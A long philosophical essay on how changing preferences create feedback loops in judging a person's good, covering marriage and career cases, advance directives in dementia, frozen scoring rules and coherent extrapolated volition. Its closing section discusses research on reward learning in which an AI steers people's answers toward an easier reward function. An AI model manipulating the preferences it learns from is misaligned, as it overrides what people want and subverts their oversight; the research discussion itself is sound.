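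The page also considers one person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could ask her to choose from all three, give her the topping she would enjoy most, or let her choose for herself and make sure the pizza is not poisonous. The last option applies best to the three lives, because asking each delegate to choose from all three produces the tie again, and going by enjoyment again requires comparing selves.

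### Delegates who want to do harm

A more serious difficulty arises when the delegates represent different people. In this version of CEV, everyone on Earth has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide the outcome. Cederborg (2023) argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this gives extra power to people who want to hurt others.

He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want an AI to punish all heretics as severely as possible. They would accept a lesser punishment if they could be almost sure of getting it. Everyone else's delegates believe that even a few votes for the maximum punishment give it some chance of happening, so they agree to vote for the lesser one.

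Some invented figures show how expensive this can be. Suppose that one delegate in 100 is a fanatic, and that for everyone else a good future is worth 1, the lesser punishment −50 and the maximum punishment −10,000. Without a deal, they expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −99.01

They therefore accept −50 to avoid the risk of losing a lottery that will not take place. If they had refused, they would have won by 99 votes to 1 and had their good future. The trick that led them to accept was meant to protect minorities.

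Telling the delegates the truth would remove the fanatics' advantage, but Cederborg says any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. His follow-up, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), discusses the power of such majorities under a rule that always picks an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Cederborg suggests restricting which preferences count. A preference about a man called Steve would count only if it showed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it, so the fanatics could no longer threaten him.

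Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. He wrote that if 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they can take over the whole future by bargaining from a lottery. He agreed that this was reason enough not to start from a lottery, and added that people of present-day intelligence probably should not attempt CEV anyway. The same page had earlier recommended Bostrom's model because it would let a small group that cared strongly about animals protect them from a mostly indifferent majority. Both results come from letting a minority concentrate its influence on what it cares about most, so a designer who wants only the protection of animals needs another rule about which preferences deserve influence.

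A parliament of one woman's possible selves could have a milder version of the problem. One of them may be a bitter penitent who thinks she deserves to suffer, and who could demand concessions in return for not voting for something worse. Cederborg's repair is hard to apply here, because every delegate's preferences are about the same woman. To decide whether the penitent's wishes count, the designer would have to ask whether the woman approves of counting them, and the penitent is one of the people she could become. If her present self answers, her present preferences have authority over all the other delegates.

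## Judging by the preferences held at the start

The simplest way to break a feedback loop is to judge every outcome by one set of preferences, usually those a person has when she makes a decision. This includes outcomes in which she would no longer have those preferences.

Earlier, we defined F(x) as the option a person would rank first by p(x), the preferences she would have after taking option x. If we replace p(x) with her starting preferences, F(x) is the same option for every x. The verdict cannot alternate or cycle, because her choice cannot change the preferences used to reach it.

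In the marriage case, suppose the unmarried woman already has the attitudes she would keep if she stayed single, rating marriage at 8 and single life at 6. On this view, marriage is better for her, and it remains better after the wedding, when she has come to wish she were single, because her new attitudes do not count.

Suppose instead that she married young and is deciding whether to divorce. She starts with attitudes of −2 to marriage and 0 to single life, so by the same rule single life is better for her. The grid is the same in both versions, and only the preferences she starts with differ. In both, the rule implies that she should leave the life she has.

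The rule is more useful in the career case, where each career would lead to preferences that support it. If the philosopher slightly prefers the idea of Oxford before he has moved anywhere, the rule favors Oxford. The rule also blocks preference engineering. The woman in the inland flat longs for the sea now, so a pill that would make her love the flat adds nothing to the flat's score. But the rule protects only the preferences a person has at the start, so it doesn't help a girl whose family has already taught her to want only a household to run.

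### Keeping the first preferences in force

Most people make more than one major decision in their lives, so this approach must specify which moment counts as the start. If the woman marries and later considers divorce, her preferences at the time of the second decision favour divorce, and the feedback loop returns. To avoid it, she has to keep judging by her original preferences even after she no longer holds them.

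Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) gives a small example of how hard this can be. At one o'clock Pettigrew wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty.

| Time | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before logging on | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |
| After five minutes online | Thirty minutes | Five minutes | None |
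| Afterwards | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |

If he always acts on his latest preferences, he stays for thirty minutes, which he ranks last both before and afterwards. If he foresees this, he may not log on, which is his second choice. To get his first choice, five minutes, he has to hold himself to his earlier preferences. He could install an app that logs him out, or resolve to stop and keep to his resolution.

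In decision theory, *resolute choice* is the policy of choosing the plan that looks best at the start and then following it exactly. Pettigrew objects that anyone who made such a plan for her whole life could never rationally form a new preference and act on it. He sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should control her later choices so tightly.

Pettigrew illustrates the objection with the example of adopting a child. He has a close group of friends and helps to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and he prefers this life to being a parent. But he knows that if he adopted a child, he would come to love the child and prefer being a parent. He notes that people are readier to side with the earlier preferences in the social media case than in cases like this one. The craving to stay online soon passes and his earlier preferences return, whereas a parent's new preferences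 usually last. So when we side with the earlier preferences, it may be because he has them for most of his life rather than because he had them first.

### The rigid reading of "actual"

Philosophers have a version of this rule that fixes a world instead of a date. "Actual preferences" can mean the preferences a person has in whichever life she ends up leading, which makes the standard depend on her choice. But "actual" can also refer to our own world, even in a sentence about how things might have been. When someone says she could have been taller than she actually is, "actually" refers to her real height. On this *rigid* reading, a person's preferences in our world determine how good every possible life would be for her, whatever she would have wanted in those lives. Wlodek Rabinowicz defended a similar approach for preference utilitarianism in a 1996 paper with Jan Österberg.

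That paper also distinguishes two views of where the value lies when someone gets what she wants. On the *object* view, the thing she wants has value. On the *satisfaction* view, the value lies in the combination of wanting it and getting it. The rigid reading fits the object view well. If a woman's present wish to be honest makes honesty good for her, it can make honesty good for her even in a future where she no longer cares about it. On the satisfaction view, her honesty in that future would have no such value, because she would no longer want it.

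The rigid reading gives consistent answers about lives a person did not lead. If a woman is in fact single, marriage is better for her by 8 to 6, and marriage would still have been better for her if she had married. But the reading is less useful to someone who has not yet chosen. In Bykvist's grid, her attitudes depend on which life she actually leads, and she does not know that before she decides. To decide using the rigid reading, she has to add a date and count only the preferences she actually has now.

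The rigid reading gives no way to compare the possible lives of a child who was never conceived, such as a childhood in the city and one in the country, because that child has no preferences. A couple may have preferences about the child they decided not to have, but Bykvist insists that a person's own preferences must determine her well-being.

A defender could limit the theory to people who exist at some time, since nobody has to choose a home for a child who will never exist. Although that is reasonable in hindsight, the couple may want to compare the two childhoods before they decide whether to have her. If they have her, her preferences will count, but they may depend on where she grows up, and she has no starting preferences to settle the matter. The defender could judge each of her possible lives by the preferences she would have in it, but would then have to explain why we should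 not judge everyone else's possible lives the same way.

Bykvist also objects that the rigid reading ignores how a changed person would feel about her own life. He thinks this gives up one of the main virtues of a preference-based account, its flexibility when people change.

The best reply is that starting preferences can take account of later ones. Pettigrew describes someone who at twenty prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train, but at ninety prefers the train, when the rollercoaster would make her feel sick and faint. If what she wants at both ages is physical pleasure, her preferences at twenty already favour the train for her old age. A person can also want her later self to have whatever she wants at that point.

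This reply makes the later self depend on the earlier self's goodwill. A young ascetic who despises comfort may refuse to save for an old age in which he will long for a warm room. By his starting preferences, a cold room is better for him, which is hard to believe when he is old and longing for warmth. It is also unclear which underlying preference would stay the same through adoption, as the wish for physical pleasure does in the train case.

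### Wishes written down before dementia

Some people sign an *advance directive* so that their earlier preferences will govern their later care. The document sets out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. The conflict between earlier and later preferences is especially sharp in dementia, because a patient may want treatment she refused in writing years before.

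The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, defended the authority of the wishes a person had before dementia. He began by asking why we let people make bad decisions about their own lives. On the *evidentiary view*, we do so because people usually know their own interests best. This view gives little support to an advance directive about dementia, since the person who signs it has never had dementia and her preferences will probably change.

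Dworkin rejects the evidentiary view because we also let people act against what they believe to be their interests. For example, a smoker may wish she did not smoke, and a patient may refuse a treatment so that someone in greater need can have it. On the *integrity view*, which he prefers, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. Someone who does not want doctors to prolong her life if she develops dementia is making a judgement about the character of her whole life. Dworkin therefore thinks that respecting her autonomy includes respecting this decision, even after she can no longer make such judgements. He calls this *precedent autonomy*.

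He tests the idea with the case of a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions. The man has signed a document refusing them even if he later asks for one. After an accident he needs a transfusion to survive, and he asks for it. In one version he is competent and finds that he wants to live. In the other, the accident has temporarily deranged him. The table compares these cases with that of a dementia patient who signed a similar refusal and now pleads for treatment.

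| Patient | Wants treatment now | Will regret it later | Competent when he asks | Dworkin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness who finds he wants to live | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treat |
| Temporarily deranged Witness | Yes | Yes | No | Do not treat |
| Patient with severe dementia | Yes | No | No | Do not treat |

In both versions, the Witness wants the transfusion and will be appalled by it afterwards, so neither his present wish nor his later regret can explain the different verdicts. Dworkin concludes that an earlier decision stands unless the person changes his mind while still in charge of his life.

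Dworkin admits that this has "austere consequences" for patients with dementia. Doctors might have to let someone die who very much wants to live. He allows that they may have other good reasons to treat the patient, such as humanity, but says that doing so would violate the patient's autonomy. He also limits the right to people who actually made a decision with such circumstances in mind. Relatives cannot supply that decision by guessing what would have suited the patient's character, so the right does not affect the care of most people with dementia.

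Doctors who refuse the deranged Witness a transfusion act on values that he would hold again if he survived, whereas a patient with severe dementia will not regain her earlier values. This difference may matter more than Dworkin allows. He treats the Witness's expected regret only as confirmation that the man had not changed his mind while competent. But the prospect of recovery also makes the case resemble Pettigrew's half-hour online, where the earlier preferences soon return.

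Pettigrew also asks whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each of her successive selves. If it belongs to the whole person, she exercises it by signing a directive, but if each self has its own, signing may take options away from a later self who will want them. Dworkin assumes that the same person survives even the most serious dementia, and he accepts that many of his conclusions would fail if she did not.

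### The present patient

Respecting a person's autonomy may not be good for her, so Dworkin needed a further argument about well-being. His 1993 book *Life's Dominion* makes that argument using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He distinguishes enjoyment from *critical interests*, which concern what a person believes makes her life good as a whole, such as raising her children well. He thinks someone with severe dementia can no longer form critical interests, so the ones she formed earlier still determine what is good for her life as a whole.

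The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that the patient as she is now should have priority. People cannot know before dementia how their values and appreciation of life will change, so she denies that an advance directive expresses a well-informed wish. Studies of dialysis patients partly support her, because healthy people expected those patients to be in a worse mood than they were. Someone who signs a directive because she expects to be miserable may have made the same mistake. If so, her wish would lose much of its authority on an informed-preference account.

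Dresser's argument is weaker when someone expects to be cheerful and still refuses treatment. A scholar may think that years of contentment without her work or her memories would spoil the life she has tried to lead. Her forecast is correct, so telling her how happy Margo was might not change her mind. To overrule her directive, we would need a reason to prefer her later contentment to her earlier values, even though her wish was well informed.

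Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, takes a position between these two. She accepts most of Dworkin's ideas, but argues that patients with dementia can still generate critical interests, because their capacity to value things can remain largely intact. For example, a man who cannot remember yesterday might still take pride in helping his neighbours on the ward and feel ashamed when he lets them down. If so, he has values now, and we need not choose between his old values and his present pleasures. But Jaworska's argument helps less with a patient who has lost the capacity to value anything, and Dworkin and Dresser would still disagree about her.

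In *Still There*, Carter suggests that those who make decisions for a patient should compare the values behind her advance directive with the values she expresses now. If she is plainly content, they may have to overrule the directive because she has abandoned the values it was based on. Her present values therefore take priority, though her carers have to interpret them. Carter concedes that most Western societies lack the institutions to do this well.

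How much weight an advance directive should have may also depend on the kind of treatment. Shelton considers directives critically important for people who want to avoid burdensome life-prolonging treatment in advanced dementia. But he uses the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser to argue that directives should count for less in decisions about feeding than people have often assumed.

A Dutch case shows how a legal system can combine the two standards. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, based on her earlier written request. A court acquitted the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may act on such a request even if the patient can no longer express her will. But the law also requires that the patient be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Earlier preferences are therefore necessary but not sufficient,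 and a contented patient like Margo would not qualify for euthanasia, however clearly she had once asked for it.

Wijsbek (2022) writes in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* that the verdict provisionally settled the legal debate but not the public one. Three philosophical questions remain. Is the patient the same person who wrote the directive? If so, could she have foreseen what living with dementia would be like? And if she could, did that give her authority over her later self, even against that self's will?

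### Weighing past, present and future

Pettigrew's alternative, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is to treat a person as a collective of selves with different values, rather than let the preferences of a single moment decide. The self making a decision evaluates each option by a weighted average of its own utilities, those of past selves, and those of the future selves who would exist if it took that option.

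To apply this to the marriage case, suppose that the woman dreamed of marrying when she was a girl, and that all her selves' attitudes are on a common scale. The weights below are only an illustration:

| Self | Weight | Marriage | Single life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| Present | 0.6 | 8 | 6 |
| Future, living the life in that column | 0.3 | −2 | 6 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.2** | **5.6** |

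Her past and present selves both prefer marriage, but single life comes out slightly ahead because her married self would be so disappointed.

If we leave out the past, we can see how the verdict depends on the weights. Let *w* be the weight of her present self and 1 − *w* the weight of her future self:

marriage = 8w − 2(1 − w) = 10w − 2

single life = 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

Marriage is better only if *w* is greater than 0.8. When *w* is 1, she judges by her starting preferences. When *w* is 0, she follows Bykvist's diagonal rule and compares how each future self would feel about its own life. Pettigrew's average, without the past selves, covers everything between these two positions.

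With a moderate weight, the outcome also no longer depends on whether she starts married or single. If she is already married, staying married scores −2 whatever the weights are. Divorce scores 0 × *w* + 6(1 − *w*), assuming that she would regain a single woman's attitudes, and this is never below 0. So if *w* is below 0.8, she should end up single either way. If *w* is above 0.8, the loop remains, because she should marry if she is single and divorce if she is married.

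We can describe the dispute over Margo in the same way. Suppose her earlier self has an attitude of −8 to living on with dementia, her present self has an attitude of 5, and death counts as 0 for both. Treatment is then better for her if her earlier self has less than about 38 per cent of the weight. But this does not settle the dispute, because Dworkin could reply that she had a right to decide, whatever weight her earlier attitude gets in the average. Dresser could ask why a self who will never return should have any weight.

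Averaging may also help with *nudges*, which are attempts to influence people's choices without removing any options. Under one popular test, a nudge is acceptable if the person is happy with it afterwards. Pettigrew describes a man who is strongly opposed to adopting a child until his government persuades him through subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child and is glad the government did it, so the nudge passes the test. Judging by his starting preferences would rule it out. But that approach might also rule out listing the flu jab first on a form for someone who was mildly against having it and is later pleased that he did. In another paper, Pettigrew draws on his weighted account to look for a better test.

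### When the weights depend on the choice

The result depends on who sets the weights given to a person's past, present and future selves. Pettigrew asks whether the deciding self should count for more than the others, and whether past selves must count at all. In his 2019 book, he argues that a self should get more weight the closer its values are to those of the deciding self. This has some appeal, since a person may feel alienated from a decision that rests on values she despises. But the weights then depend on which option she is considering, because different options lead to future selves with different values.

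Suppose that a future self gets a weight of 0.3 if it shares the present self's values, but only 0.1 if it does not. The single woman would keep her values by staying single, so single life still scores 6. If she married, her values would change, so marriage scores

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7

The rule therefore implies that she should marry, but it has discounted the one self who would object. With a weight of 0.3 for both future selves, it would have implied that she should not.

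She can work out both scores before she chooses, so there is no loop yet. After the wedding she is a different self and has to measure closeness from her new values, so the loop returns. Staying married now scores −2, and divorce scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so she should divorce. Once she is single again and has regained her old values, she should remarry. If every future self had a weight of 0.3, she would have stayed single.

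Giving up the discount would leave a person open to preference engineering. Suppose the woman in the inland flat now has attitudes of 6 to the coast and −3 to the flat, and would still have an attitude of 6 to the coast if she moved there. Suppose also that any future self has a weight of 0.4 and her present self has the remaining 0.6. With the original pill, which would raise her attitude to the flat to 9, the coast scores 6 and the flat 1.8. But a stronger pill that raised it to 90 would give the flat a score of 34.2. If we discount the self who has taken this pill, cutting its weight to 0.05 because its values are so unlike her present ones, the flat's score falls to 1.65, below the coast's 6. But the same discount makes the other woman go back and forth between marriage and divorce.

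The married woman could stop the alternation by always measuring closeness to the values she had when she first decided. But her first self would then have authority over her later selves again, this time because its values would determine the weights.

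## Freezing the rules of evaluation

A person can try to break a feedback loop by letting her preferences change and fixing only the rules for judging her possible lives, meaning the criteria and the procedure for applying them. Shmi, a commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post who suspected that feedback loops caused the puzzles about ideal advisors, proposed this remedy. Ideal advisors and parliaments of possible selves judge by outlooks that their experiences have shaped. Shmi thought that the criteria should instead be acceptable to the original person, and complained that nobody had set any in advance.

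### A scoring rule chosen beforehand

The proposal has four steps:

1. The person chooses some goods and gives each a weight. Shmi's examples are longevity, happiness, having children and influence on the world.
2. A computer simulates the lives open to her and works out a weighted average of each life's scores for these goods.
3. She takes one of the ten lives with the highest averages, or the highest-scoring life that she finds acceptable.
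4. She can repeat the exercise later with different criteria.

Shmi also suggested replacing Sobel's advisor, who forgets each life before starting the next, with separate copies of the person who live their lives at the same time. The copies cannot influence one another, and under a scoring rule none of them has to compare the lives afterwards.

The following scores, from 0 to 10, are invented. One set of weights gives 0.4 to longevity, 0.4 to happiness and 0.2 to influence. The other gives 0.2 to longevity, 0.2 to happiness and 0.6 to influence.

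| Life | Longevity | Happiness | Influence | Average, influence at 0.2 | Average, influence at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 9 | 7 | 2 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Doctor | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Campaigner | 4 | 5 | 10 | 5.6 | 7.8 |

Changing the weights can reverse the ranking. If longevity and happiness share the remaining weight equally, the librarian's life ranks first when influence has a weight below about 0.27, the doctor's when the weight is between about 0.27 and a third, and the campaigner's when it is above a third. So the woman still has to decide how much she cares about influence, but she decides before she has spent twenty years among campaigners who think nothing matters more. She also has to fix the scoring scales, because halving every score for influence has the same effect on the ranking as halving its weight.

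Shmi did not want the person to take the top-scoring life automatically, because it might fit the wording of her rule but not what she meant. A rule that rewards only long life and happiness might give its highest score to a life in which doctors keep her sedated and blissful until she is 120. She can refuse that life, but only by using values she left out of the rule. How much she can refuse depends on how many lives are simulated. If there are only three, all of them make the top ten and the rule excludes nothing. With thousands, the top ten might be nearly identical, such as the same librarian's life in ten different towns.

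Once she has fixed the weights and scales, choosing a life cannot change its score. The rule is also more flexible than judging everything by the preferences she has at the start, because the happiness column records how she would feel in each life, given what she would have come to enjoy by then. But this flexibility also makes the rule vulnerable to preference engineering. A pill that made her blissful in her inland flat would raise the flat's score for happiness without changing the weights. Bykvist's diagonal rule is similar, since it is a fixed rule that takes changeable attitudes as input.

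### What has to be frozen

Shmi blamed verdicts like "better off dead" and the "insane parliament" on feedback between preferences, and claimed that this method would avoid them. Shmi did not claim that it would find the best possible life.

The claim holds for the death verdict if the frozen rules include the neutral point. If the woman gives death a fixed score of 0, all three lives score higher under both sets of weights, and an advisor who has known better lives cannot change death's score. She could also leave death out of the comparison, but then she could never use the rule to conclude that a man in unrelievable pain would be better off dead. Either way, she must define the criteria carefully. If "happiness" means happiness as judged by someone who has lived all the lives, that judge's disappointment can lower the scores even though the weights stay the same.

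A scoring rule replaces the parliament and, like the diagonal rule, places every life on a single scale, so it avoids circular votes. Someone who wants to keep the parliament has to freeze its seats, a rule for ending circular votes and a test for excluding mad delegates, and freezing a bad test does not improve it.

In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Kis discusses a similar dispute about constitutions. The standard model for binding oneself is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that the sirens' song will make him want to swim to his death. Ulysses has good reason to trust his earlier judgement over his later one. Jeremy Waldron objects that a constitution's framers have no such advantage over later citizens who disagree with them. Stephen Holmes gives a different reason for making a decision procedure hard to change: a group cannot decide anything if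 its members can always reopen the question of how to decide.

A woman who freezes her scoring rule rarely has Ulysses' advantage, since the later selves she binds will often know more than she does. Holmes's reason does apply to her, because she will never settle on one of three lives if each new self can call another vote. But it supports only having some settled rule, not giving influence a weight of 0.2 in particular. Kis adds that a procedure can deserve protection because it is more likely than its rivals to lead to correct decisions. This defense works for someone who uses a scoring rule as evidence of a person's good, but not for someone who thinks the rule *makes* the winning life good for her, because on that view no correct answer exists apart from the rule.

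### Whether "loop" adds anything

Shmi's approach to loops came from physics. Part of Shmi's doctoral work concerned Gödel's solution to the equations of general relativity, in which a traveller could return to her own past. Shmi had noticed that such loops spoil arguments and calculations, and had made a habit of removing them first.

Another participant in the discussion thought the idea was a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that fails to hide the details it was meant to. The participant suggested that calling the problems "loopy" might not add much if Shmi had to work so hard to explain what the loops were and why they caused trouble.

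This is a fair criticism of how broadly Shmi used the word "loop". Shmi's examples included two idealised selves who disagree and a parliament whose members vote and trade, and "disagreement" describes both well enough. "Loop" is more useful in the marriage case. Someone who sees only a disagreement there may hope to settle it by asking the woman again after the wedding, without predicting that the wedding will have changed her answer.

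### Extrapolating once

Shmi found an example of the remedy in a description of CEV that Muehlhauser and Williamson quote. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) writes that the intention is that "our volition be extrapolated once and acted on". Shmi commented that the word "once" breaks the loop. Tarleton contrasts CEV with programming a particular moral theory into a machine, and says the machine should instead discover what goals we would want on reflection. CEV freezes a procedure at the start and leaves the criteria open, whereas Shmi's example freezes the criteria as well.

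Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, calls the starting procedure the *initial dynamic*. A dynamic uses knowledge about people's minds to work out what they would want under the specified improvements. This one is "initial" because its purpose is to find out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or something that is not an AI at all. The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right, but their first version must work well enough to identify the replacement people would want.

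Suppose an AI extrapolated people's wishes every year and acted on the result. Its actions would affect how people lived and what they cared about, so the next year it would consult people it had helped to shape. If it instead extrapolated only once, from people as they were before it first acted, their later changes could not affect the starting point.

Some dependence remains even inside the single extrapolation. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look ahead for anything people would later regret, but he noticed that the AI's output would be one of the main forces shaping the future in which they would have those regrets. The output would then depend on a forecast of attitudes that depended on the output. In 2004 he was still looking for an order of evaluation that would stop this from becoming "an infinite recursion". He also gives an example with the same pattern as the marriage case, in which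 you would not want a banana if you got one tomorrow but would complain if you didn't get one. He calls such conflicts *muddle*.

In answering a reader's question about wisdom, Yudkowsky hoped to avoid a circular definition by working in steps. We first ask how a person would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. We then make her wiser in that sense and ask her for a new definition. Each question has a definite person to answer it, whereas if we defined wisdom as whatever she would call wisdom if she were wiser, we would already need the definition to make her wiser. Her answers may or may not settle into a steady state, just as the pianist's monthly decisions sometimes settled and sometimes ran away.

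Where the answers settle may depend on where they start. Yudkowsky accepted that different initial dynamics might lead to different end points, each the best by its own criterion, and said he would not mind as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". That is sensible for someone who wants a good future and does not need the best one, but it relies on a standard for a nice place to live that does not come from any one of the end points.

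The procedure also needs a rule for when to give up. If people's extrapolated wishes are too muddled or unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or to shut down safely, instead of guessing.

Having only one attempt makes mistakes more serious, so Arbital presents CEV as a possible target for a project's second AI, after a first one with more limited tasks. However, Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing-list message that people's extrapolated volition might choose to change its own dynamic. If the new dynamic consulted people again every year, the yearly loop would return, but with the approval of the people whose wishes the AI had first extrapolated.

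### Someone who already has a scoring rule

The participant who disliked the word "loop" also asked why anyone with a well-defined utility function would need the rest of the apparatus. Shmi replied that the weighted average was only an example of how breaking a loop avoids some complications, not an attempt to solve the whole problem of CEV.

Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *On the limits of idealized values*. He imagines a robot with a slot in its design where the programmers have written "maximise paperclips". We can find out what is valuable relative to this robot just by reading the slot. More information would help the robot make paperclips, but we would not need to ask what an idealised version of it would want.

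Likewise, once the woman has fixed her weights and scales, she does not need an idealised self to rank the lives. She still needs the simulations, because she may not know how long she would live as a campaigner or how happy she would be. But most people have no such weights to write down. Carlsmith describes human beliefs, values and ways of thinking as a tangle, which idealisation is supposed to turn into something like the contents of the robot's slot. In Shmi's first step, the woman has to do this work herself, before she has any help.

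She will probably leave things out. Yudkowsky objected to giving an AI a short list of moral principles, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Even if the programmers captured ten of them accurately, he thought, the AI would disregard the rest, and might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. She could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by forgetting to list friendship. Her rule would then rank a lonely life equal to a sociable one if both were equally long, happy and influential. She might notice the omission when she looked at the top ten, but only if she could see that those lives had scored highly by sacrificing friendships.

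### Verdicts the original person would reject

The same critic also challenged Shmi's requirement that the criteria be acceptable to the original person. Suppose a drug has convinced a man that drinking bleach would be great. His idealised self would be free of the drug's influence and would disagree, which is the point of idealising him. But if he has to approve the criteria while drugged, he may approve ones that favour drinking it.

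Shmi could reply that a person can accept criteria without accepting every verdict they lead to. The drugged man may still care about living a long time, and under a rule based on longevity he should leave the bleach alone. A woman may be dismayed that her weights favour the library over campaigning, but see that this follows from what she said she cared about. This reply is harder to reconcile with Shmi's third step, which lets the person turn down a life because she finds it unacceptable.

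Yudkowsky considered a similar veto for CEV. Before the AI acted, a "Last Judge" could look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He was unsure about the idea and asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" Much about the America of 2000 would have horrified an American of 1800, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from the past might therefore reject moral progress along with mistakes. But Yudkowsky was also unwilling to trust an AI that nobody had checked.

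If the programmers rejected an outcome, he would let them try again, but he thought the limit should be about three attempts. A choice among three gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a choice between two equal options. With many more attempts, they could search for the result that suited them. By the same measure, choosing among ten lives gives Shmi's chooser about 3.3 bits. She has more right to influence her own life than programmers have to influence everyone's, but those bits come from her present preferences, not from the frozen rule.

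### Who chooses the procedure

If the woman fixes only a procedure for reflecting, as CEV does, to avoid choosing weights too early, she still has to rely on her values to choose the procedure. Carlsmith argues that the facts alone do not pick one out. For example, a parliament needs voting rules, and someone who revises her principles to fit her intuitions has to decide how much a simple principle is worth when it conflicts with a strong intuition.

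If her present attitudes determine the procedure, she may find that they conflict. Carlsmith says that telling her to use the best procedure is like telling a group that cannot agree on a voting method to choose one by the best method. Her present choice would also be beyond criticism. Suppose she endorses a way of reflecting and then learns that it would lead her to give up something she cherishes. She could reasonably conclude that the procedure was flawed, but she could not act on this conclusion if she had already frozen the procedure.

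Using the procedure that her idealised self would choose does not help much either, because we would first have to know how to idealise her. Carlsmith thinks it would be too easy to satisfy a requirement only that the self who comes out of a procedure endorse it. Someone who brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could probably also make her see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

One of his examples shows how a loop can affect the choice of procedure. An altruist learns that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, as it does most readers, although the book contains no falsehoods or logical errors. She has to decide whether her reflection should include reading it. If she leaves it out, she will remain an altruist and be glad that she avoided it. If she includes it, she will become an egoist and think that the book opened her eyes. Both procedures are self-endorsing,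 like the philosopher's two careers. Freezing one of them before she starts prevents her from switching later, but gives her no reason to choose it over the other.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested proceeding by small steps, with the person at each step approving the next. She might first correct her most obvious errors and then let her improved self decide how to go on. Carlsmith finds this reasonable as a way of deciding whom to trust. But the commenter admitted that the method would stop being useful after the first few steps, when the most urgent faults were gone and the hard questions about the best kind of idealisation remained.

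Carlsmith concludes that a person must at some point choose which processes and hypothetical selves to trust, and that this choice partly creates her standard instead of discovering it. Freezing her rules in advance is one such choice. But on his view she is still free to reject the selves that her procedure leads to, so she can hardly treat the frozen rules as the final authority on what is good for her.

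### Revising the rules on a schedule

Shmi's fourth step allows this freedom by letting the person adjust the criteria over time. But if the life she has chosen affects how she adjusts them, the feedback loop returns, though it runs more slowly.

Suppose the woman in the earlier example starts with a weight of 0.2 for influence and reconsiders it every ten years. With her first weights, she becomes a librarian. After ten quiet years she longs to change the world and wants a weight of 0.6, so she becomes a campaigner. Ten years of campaigning exhaust her, and she wants the weight back at 0.2. If she adopts the weight she wants each time, she will change careers every decade.

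She could revise more cautiously by moving only halfway to the weight she wants. Her first revision then raises the weight on influence from 0.2 to 0.4, and she still becomes a campaigner. The next lowers it to 0.3, at which the doctor's life scores highest, at 6.35 against 6.2 for the librarian's and 6.15 for the campaigner's. If being a doctor leaves her content with her weights, she remains one. But this works only if an intermediate life is available. If she could not be a doctor, she would keep moving between the other two lives, though not necessarily at every revision.

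A slow schedule has some value even when it doesn't end the loop. It keeps people from rewriting the rules because of one bad week, much as Waldron thinks a delay before passing laws could deal with brief public panics. It helps less with a change that lasts as long as the life that caused it, such as the librarian's longing for influence, which may be stronger after ten years than after one.

She could forbid revision, but then a mistake in her first list would be permanent. Yudkowsky was wary of putting anything into the initial dynamic that people could not later remove. He guessed that its successor would contain a bill of rights, and that people might choose to make those rights permanent. But he declined to write a bill of rights into the initial dynamic, because he expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

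## Learning systems that influence the preferences they learn

A designer who doubts she can write down a machine's goals correctly can have the machine learn them from people. Researchers usually represent such goals as a *reward function*, a rule that scores each course of events. If the machine finishes learning before it acts, its actions cannot affect what it learned. But if it keeps learning while it acts, it may get a higher score by changing people's answers than by doing what they wanted.

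### Steering the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts the matching reward function. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy, so a child who adopts it gets a reward of 10, while a child who adopts the doctor's gets 1. The child stands for a machine that tries to maximise whatever reward function it ends up with.

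If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child will ask the mother, because that leads to a reward of 10 instead of 1. This learning process is *riggable*, meaning that the learner's actions can change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts that the learner's actions cannot change. Those actions can then affect only how much the learner finds out about the facts. The child's learning process would be uninfluenceable if the parents were certain to agree, because asking either one would reveal the same fact.

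Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say. The expected answer is then the same whichever parent the child asks, so the child cannot rig the process. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines the career.

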